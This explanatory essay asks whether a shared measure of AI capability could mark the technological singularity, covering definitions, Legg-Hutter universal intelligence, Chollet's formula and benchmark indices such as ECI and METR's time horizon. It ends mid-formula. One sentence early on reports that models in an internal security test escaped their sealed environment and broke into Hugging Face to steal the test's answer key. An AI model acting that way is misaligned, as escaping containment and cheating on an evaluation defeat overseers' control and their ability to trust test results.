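# Could an agreed measure of AI capability define a threshold for the technological singularity?

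## What the singularity means and why people ask for a number

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. The name comes from mathematics. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. Since the 1950s writers have used the name for several different events, and there is no agreed measure of when the point is reached.

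In July 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry said the singularity had begun. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July, a claim he had been making since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In a podcast interview released three days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". He also described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*.

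Most of the researchers whom journalists then asked disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral. Russell pointed to Altman's own forecast that AI could carry out a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, replied that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, sided with Altman and cited an incident from the same month. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models had escaped their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answer key. Yaniv Romano of the Technion also thought the singularity might have arrived, because AI models now solve mathematical problems that people cannot (*Has the AI Singularity Already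 Arrived?*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

These answers apply different tests. Romano compares machines with people, Barrat looks at control, and Russell looks at who does the research. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech, who wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tested their claim against four definitions (loss of control, a merger of people with machines, a future no one can foresee, and a machine far beyond any human) and rejected it under each.

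A shared definition would help, though perhaps less than expected. TechCentral asked two South African experts, the technologist Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, whether the singularity had started. Both looked for AI that speeds up the making of better AI, but they had no agreed threshold for how much speedup would count. Sidley concluded that the singularity had started, while Rosman would not confidently say so.

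### Some vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, whereas earlier systems matched them only in the speciality they were built for. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds people. Most writers treat AGI as a milestone on the way to the singularity, and people also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that it effectively had, but according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

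A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes two. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles of a kind not included in the system's training. On 24 July 2026, the best model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI, while people generally score close to 100%.

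Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does some or all of the work of making better AI, which then does the same work better. Shivam writes that it can in principle be checked, since a system either does this or does not. The situation in 2026 was less clear-cut, because AI was already doing part of the work while people, as Axios notes, still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described a "larval version" of the process and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. There are many stages between the two, and someone has to decide which of them counts before a yes-or-no test can be used.

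### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The oldest of the usual sources is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which he recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention computers or machine intelligence.

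In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

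Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the singularity its current name and most of its current meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. The essay calls two different things the essence of the singularity. One is "superhumanity", without which von Neumann's accelerating progress would bring only a glut of riches, and the other is the "intellectual runaway". Vinge also described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", which concerns the people doing the modelling. AI was only one of Vinge's routes to the singularity. Large computer networks might become superhumanly intelligent, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. A measure that scores only AI systems would miss the two routes that enhance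 humans.

Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. A period has no single moment of arrival, and Kurzweil wrote even then that "we are now in the early stages of this transition". His view is closer to Altman's idea of gradual change than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests by describing Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end people may dispute.

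Kurzweil also distinguished the singularity from a mathematical singularity, since growth rates would look almost vertical but remain finite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, keeps the mathematical sense and defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level, which need not be infinite. Hutter uses an argument from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how an infinity could arise. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Under ordinary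 exponential growth, with a doubling every two years forever, speed would be finite at every date.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes the strict condition as the limit A(t) → ∞ as t → n, where A is the level of AI development, t is time and n is the date of the singularity. This "strong" singularity is attractive because nobody has to choose a value of A, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every value. However, nobody can observe it. Hutter and Kendiukhov both accept that physics prevents an actual infinity, so n is the date at which a fitted curve would go to infinity if the growth kept its form.

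### A level, a process or a limit of prediction

Behind these definitions lie three kinds of event, and each calls for a different kind of number.

Some define the singularity as the point at which machines reach a level of capability above that of people. Examples are Good's ultraintelligent machine, Vinge's superhumanity and Kendiukhov's "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. The number would then be a value on a capability measure, meaning any rule that assigns an AI system a number for how capable it is. Setting that value also requires placing people on the same measure and specifying which people. Good required a machine far above the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, while Romano accepted one that could solve mathematics problems people had failed to solve. In the summer of 2026, AI met Romano's standard but not Good's. On 1 August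 OpenAI published machine-checked solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, a week after the best model had failed more than two-thirds of ARC-AGI.

Even for a simple physical measure, the human value is very uncertain. Kendiukhov uses processor speed as an illustration and cites estimates of the brain's speed from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. If machines double in speed every 18 months, as Kendiukhov assumes, they would reach the highest estimate about 57 years after the lowest.

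Others see the singularity as a process in which improvement begins to feed on itself. Good's explosion, Vinge's runaway and the series of shrinking doublings all describe this. A single model's score cannot capture such a process, so the number has to describe a rate of improvement, or how that rate responds to the capability already reached. Tom's Hardware used a number of this sort against Altman, arguing that an intelligence explosion should make capability per unit of computing power climb steeply, whereas OpenAI's own figures showed the cost of a unit of capability rising. That is a fair test of one version of the claim, but it would miss a runaway in which AI researchers made fast progress by using ever more computing power.

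AI can also reach the level and begin the process at different times. In Good's argument, the machine surpasses people first and the explosion follows. Kendiukhov points out that the order could be reversed, because an AI system might become better than people at developing AI while still behind them overall.

The third kind is a limit on prediction. Ulam hints at it, Vinge states it when he says our old models must be discarded, and press accounts often give it as the whole definition. As evidence, Vinge cited science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was moving closer to the present. This limit might be measured by how far ahead, in months or years, forecasters can do better than a guess. The singularity would be the time when that distance fell below some chosen length. AI test scores would measure only a possible cause of the fall. Likewise, measuring loss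 of control, which many definitions add to loss of foresight, would require measuring what people can still stop.

This kind of event may also be hard to notice from within. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote much of the early literature on superintelligence, compared it in July to falling into a black hole, where the traveller may feel nothing when crossing. Hutter argues that outsiders could never witness a true intelligence singularity, because what a sufficiently advanced machine society does might look to them like random noise.

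Good and Vinge both expected superhuman machines to cause runaway improvement, which would make the future impossible to predict, so they expected all three to arrive together. Using evidence of one to support a claim about another assumes that those causal links hold. Romano's mathematics is evidence of high ability in one field, but it supports the claim that runaway improvement has begun only if skill at mathematics carries over to building AI.

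### What a numerical threshold needs

People also want a number for practical reasons. In the same fortnight as Altman's remark, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement that, in Shivam's account, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the most advanced AI development. Governments would use them if automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could track. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote there that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Someone would have to decide when research had reached that point, and rivals who distrust each other would find that easier if they had agreed on a figure beforehand.

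Such a figure depends on a chain of six things. Suppose, for example, that somebody proposed to date the singularity by one number from the dispute, the share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that its Claude models write. Anthropic disclosed that this share was more than 80% as of May 2026.

1. There has to be an event for the number to mark. The share of code bears on the process, because the code goes partly into building the next model. It has little to do with whether machines surpass people at everything, or whether forecasts fail.
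2. There has to be a measure. Somebody must lay down what counts as written by Claude, for instance when an engineer has rewritten half of it. The measure must also track the event, and TechCentral objects that writing code is not the same as designing a successor, which takes in architecture, training data, evaluation and alignment.
3. The measure has to have a scale that can bear the claim. A percentage has a true zero, so 80% is twice 40%, but it stops at 100% and cannot register anything that happens afterwards. With scores for intelligence in general it is less clear that twice the score means twice as much of anything, and a forecast like Kurzweil's, of human intelligence multiplied a billionfold, makes sense only if it does.
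4. Somebody has to choose a value. The candidates here include 80%, 95% and 100%, and Sidley's allowance for human oversight "only at the edges" would fit more than one of them.
5. The value needs a reason, and two quite different sorts are on offer. One is a fact about AI: at 95%, say, the remaining human work no longer holds the loop back, and development changes its character. The other is a fact about people: they need a line somewhere, and this one is clear enough to act on. A speed limit has a reason of the second sort and works without any change in the car at that speed. Evidence for one sort of reason is not evidence for the other.
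6. People who did not produce the number need a way to check it. The 80% figure is public because Anthropic chose to publish it, and Rosman expects that much of the relevant evidence will at first sit inside the companies.

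## Formulas for intelligence derived from theory

A threshold for the singularity needs a measure that fits any AI system, including kinds nobody has built yet, and preferably people as well. The share of code that Claude writes describes one company, and an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Some researchers have instead tried to derive a measure from the theory of computation, without reference to any particular species or machine.

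In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed a large collection of definitions of intelligence, many by psychologists, into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

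An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, exam or practical problem can be described this way. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is the money. The player should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good player notices if they are biased and changes the guess.

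V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

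The environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

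The weighting also makes the score depend almost completely on performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. AI research and most of the other work that people associate with a singularity presumably involve these more complex environments, and performance in them hardly affects the score.

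### A scale with a top

Υ is attractive for a threshold because it gives any agent a single number that doesn't depend on what other agents can do. Legg and Hutter could rank some agents by reasoning alone. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. A simple learner, which keeps a table of the actions that have led to reward after each observation, does better, and learners with a longer memory or some ability to plan ahead do better still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below even the simple learner because it can only play chess.

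AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment compatible with its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its score is below 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no agent can earn the full reward in every environment. Υ therefore cannot go to infinity, so it cannot mark a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. It could only supply a level threshold, a fixed value that people agree to treat as marking the singularity.

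Hutter uses an imaginary chess program to show that relabelling the scale can easily bring back an infinity. The program's intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, the value for perfect play. If people report 1/(1 − I) instead of I, the values 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. The program is the same on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he adds that among very advanced agents a tiny difference in Υ might decide which survives, much as a split second decides a race.

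Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one, a tester would have to know what every shorter program produces, and some of those never stop running. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets the strict mathematical definition of random, so in practice people check for many statistical regularities. This is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but a weaker defence of it as a threshold, because people would have to act on an estimate, and two testers who sampled different environments could disagree about whether an agent had crossed the line.

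The human value of Υ is unknown too. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. They leave the question open for complex environments, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum but cannot rule it out. If they were, no machine could exceed them by much on this scale, and none could ever reach a threshold set far above the human level.

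### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To define K, Legg and Hutter must therefore choose a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent in Υ, so a change of a few bits can reverse a ranking.

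In an invented example with two environments, X and Y, agent P earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, while agent Q earns 0.2 in X and 1 in Y. X has a complexity of 1 bit on reference machine M and 3 bits on machine N, while Y has 3 bits on M and 1 bit on N.

| Reference machine | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 |
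| N | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 | 0.025 + 0.5 = 0.525 |

If the threshold were 0.4, only P would have crossed it according to M, and only Q according to N.

Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large it can be when nothing restricts the choice of machine. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward ever. They then choose the reference machine so that this environment gets 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. A modest change to the machine is enough to do this. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so making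 every ordinary program about ten bits longer reduces all the other environments to about a thousandth of their former share.

They used similar constructions to prove two more results. An AIXI built for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. And for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that makes its score almost the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

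These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. A natural machine might give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One attempt was to single out a preferred set by how easily machines can simulate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal would require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

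Legg and Veness (2011) offer a different defence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They argue that a very powerful agent will score well on any machine if it can practise on sample environments before the test. Such practice would teach an agent to avoid the action that leads to hell. But Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which are the ones people would be measuring on the way to a threshold.

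Governments and companies could choose one machine, as they do with units of measurement. But changing the machine can change which of two AI systems scores higher, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller. A threshold on Υ could work as a convention among parties who had already accepted the same machine. Anyone claiming that it marks a real change in AI would also have to explain why that machine is the right one.

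### Versions that a computer can run

One way to make the measure computable is to replace K with Levin complexity, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, used Levin complexity in the 1990s for the C-test, a set of letter puzzles. For example, the sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. Legg and Hutter consider the results from people who took the test reasonable, but they object that its puzzles are static, so it doesn't measure the ability to explore, act and learn from the consequences.

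*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive successor, the anytime intelligence test. The tester can stop it at any moment, and the longer it runs, the more accurate the score. The test also adapts to the subject's performance so far. According to New Atlas, it should suit any subject, biological or not, at any level of intelligence or speed. A measure used to define a threshold for the singularity would need to cover this range.

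*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used the prototype to test people alongside Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method from 1989. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had only three, six or nine states with random connections, and the rewarding and punishing states followed a fixed random path through them. People did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". A human score therefore exists for one test of this family, but using it as the threshold would date the singularity to the 1980s, when Q-learning was introduced.

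Legg and Veness built their own approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which stays closer to Υ. The test generates environments by writing random programs, symbol by symbol, in BF, a very small programming language. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so sampling this way favors simple environments without the need to compute K. The agent plays a fixed number of rounds in each environment, and its AIQ is its average reward. The test gives the rewards a random sign so that an agent acting at random scores zero. It discards programs that compute for too long in any round.

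They tried six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents came out in the expected order:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations
3. basic Q-learning
4. an extended form of Q-learning
5. a version that also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI

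Giving MC-AIXI more planning effort raised its score consistently, while extending its memory seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

This is encouraging, although Legg and Veness admit that agreement with the testers' expectations is weak evidence that a test measures intelligence. MC-AIXI learns slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the ranking depends on the length of the test, which a threshold would have to specify. The problem of the reference machine also remains. The ranking stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed details of BF, such as the number of symbols available, but they describe the study as "one data point" because it used only one basic machine.

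Legg and Veness tested only software. The full test would be impractical for a person, because 10,000 environments of 100,000 rounds each require a billion decisions, which would take about 32 years at one per second. People could take a shorter test, but their scores would not be comparable with a machine's scores on the full one, since the artificial agents scored lower when they had less time to learn.

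### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Υ rewards an agent for succeeding, however it came by the ability. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks that this measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" skill at any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Intelligence, in his view, is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into new skills. Leaving some subscripts aside, his formula is

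I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

where the sum runs over the possible courses of training, C, that bring the system up to the required skill. The inputs are:

- ω, the value that the tester places on the task, and θ, the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- p(C), the probability of a particular course of training. A system that learns the task only some of the time loses marks here.
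- P, the system's priors: how much of the solution its designers, or evolution, have already put into it.
- E, its experience: the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution is still missing when one combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet expresses priors (P), experience (E) and generalisation difficulty (GD) as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. In outline, the score is skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience.

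Chollet's formula can give very different results from a measure of skill, as an invented example shows. Two systems learn the same task, with ω = 1 and a required skill of 0.5. System A starts with most of the solution built in, so P = 0.8, E = 0.2 and GD = 0.1. It scores 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.05. System B starts with little and has to work out much more for itself, so P = 0.1, E = 0.4 and GD = 0.5. It scores 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose that with further training A reaches a skill of 0.9, but B never exceeds 0.6. A skill test would then rank A first, even though B is ten times as intelligent by Chollet's formula.

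The two approaches differ most sharply over a machine that looks up its answers. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent can come as close as one likes to the maximum of Υ by storing AIXI's first moves in a large enough table. Legg and Hutter had already said that they did not care whether an agent worked this way, as long as it succeeded. Chollet's formula would give such an agent a score near zero, because it had the solution from the start and did not need to generalise.

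Whether skill or learning efficiency is the better marker of a singularity depends on which event the threshold is meant to identify. Learning efficiency bears on whether AI could take up problems that no one has trained it for, which are common in research. But a system that does AI research well because its developers trained it on the entire literature could still drive recursive self-improvement, and a threshold based on Chollet's formula would miss it because the system would score low. Skill is also closer to what Good described, which was a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

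Like Υ, Chollet's formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly, and its result depends on the choice of reference machine. But its score has no built-in maximum, because priors and experience are in the denominator and the score would keep rising as a system needed less of both. This doesn't show that any real system could learn difficult tasks from almost nothing.

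The formula is also relative to a chosen set of tasks and to the values that the tester gives them. Chollet rejects the idea of an absolute scale for all intelligence. He argues that a fair comparison requires systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same skill and start from similar priors. He accepts that a machine with a broader range than ours would have an intelligence beyond that of humans, but a comparison restricted to shared tasks would leave out whatever lies outside the human range. This seriously limits its use in defining a threshold for when machines have surpassed people.

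Chollet gives no value of I for humans. Calculating one would require knowing how much of each solution evolution has already built into the brain, and psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate. He considers it generally impractical to quantify priors in full, so he proposes holding them roughly equal and counting how much experience each system needs. This is the reasoning behind ARC, now ARC-AGI, whose puzzles assume only elementary notions of objects, goals, numbers and geometry. An ARC score is the fraction of puzzles solved, not a value of I. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the score may reflect an aptitude for this type of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

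## Scores built from tests of AI systems

A further weakness of ARC-AGI, shared by every fixed test, is that it can become saturated. This happens when the best models score so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish between them. By August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 92% on the second version of ARC-AGI, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026). The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into unfamiliar environments where they must work through long series of actions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models of spring 2026. The 30.2% that Live Science reported for 24 July fits only this third version, so scores rose from under 0.5% to about 30% within months.

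FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, remained difficult for AI systems only slightly longer. When its hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If the threshold for the singularity had been a score of 95% on this tier, it would have been met after fourteen months.

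A measure that combines many tests can outlast any one of them. Three well-known measures do this: the AGI score takes its tests from human psychology, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes them from existing AI benchmarks, and the time horizon uses tasks that people have been timed doing.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities to include, Hendrycks and colleagues used psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Over about a century, psychologists have given people large numbers of tests and looked for groups of results that rise and fall together. This work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and each broad ability into narrow ones. Hendrycks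 and colleagues left out physical abilities, such as motor skills and touch, and chose ten broad abilities worth 10 percentage points each.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
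| On-the-spot reasoning | solving problems of an unfamiliar kind | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
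| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each, and its questions range from whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread to the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. A tester gives the model tasks of each kind, awards the points and adds them up. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what to test but do not supply a fixed set of questions, so testers can use better ones as they appear. The score can therefore stay useful when a particular benchmark becomes saturated, but two testers could give the same model different totals.

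*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average of the scores for the ten abilities. (That paper gives GPT-5 58%, presumably by mistake, since the ten published figures add up to 57.) A high score in one ability can therefore make up for the complete absence of another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, though a system that cannot retain anything new may not be generally intelligent. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storage. Reynolds notes that many models only imitate lasting memory, by taking in very large amounts of text at once or looking things up in an external store.

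The choice of average matters because a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. But the objection affects only thresholds below 100%. With an arithmetic mean, a model could reach 90% without any ability to store memories, but it could reach 100% only with full marks on every ability, whatever the weights.

GPT-5 is no longer close to the best available model, but researchers still use its score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its AI figures from the table Hendrycks and colleagues published thirteen months earlier.

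### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index starts from the benchmarks that AI developers already use. A simple average of the results would be misleading, because no model has taken every test and the tests differ in difficulty. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the formula

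score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) = ½, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 1, and two models score 88% and 27% on it. Because σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, the stronger model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one is 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. On another benchmark, equally steep but 2 units harder, the formula predicts 50% for the stronger model and about 5% for the weaker. A third model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73% is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and so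 1 unit above the stronger model. This works as long as enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to estimate the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks.

The zero and the unit of this scale are conventions. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the scores unchanged. Two points on the scale therefore have to be fixed by choice, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The published index stretches the raw scale to fit those two values, so the 3 units in the example are not 3 points on the index.

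The results come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and reports by developers, who may publish only their more flattering scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. Epoch uses statistics to estimate how much each benchmark reveals about general capability, but people choose which benchmarks to include, and their choice affects the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only the average score on each benchmark, not the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would therefore make its questions count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed. A model that is excellent in one speciality may also get a low ECI, which would matter if the speciality were AI research.

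Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can slightly change the scores of old models. A model could therefore cross a threshold of, say, 170 without having changed. The parties to an agreement could avoid this by freezing one version of the index, but then they couldn't use the harder benchmarks that Epoch adds later.

In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both of them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore top the index and still fall short of a competent colleague. Epoch is a single employer with its own kind of work, so the result is limited evidence about jobs in general.

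The index has no maximum, but it can't reliably separate models that answer nearly every question on its hardest benchmarks. On a benchmark of 300 questions with a steepness of 1, a model 5 units above the difficulty should get about 298 right, and one 7 units above should get all 300. In the earlier example, a two-unit difference changed the score from 50% to 88%, but here a couple of badly written questions could hide it. The index keeps working only while Epoch can find tests that the best models still fail.

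### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures their ability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. They put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

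METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at the number:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
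3. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that lets it act in many steps, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which this chance is 50%.

The curve is again logistic, and it uses the logarithm of the time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

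P(success) = σ(s (log₂ h − log₂ t))

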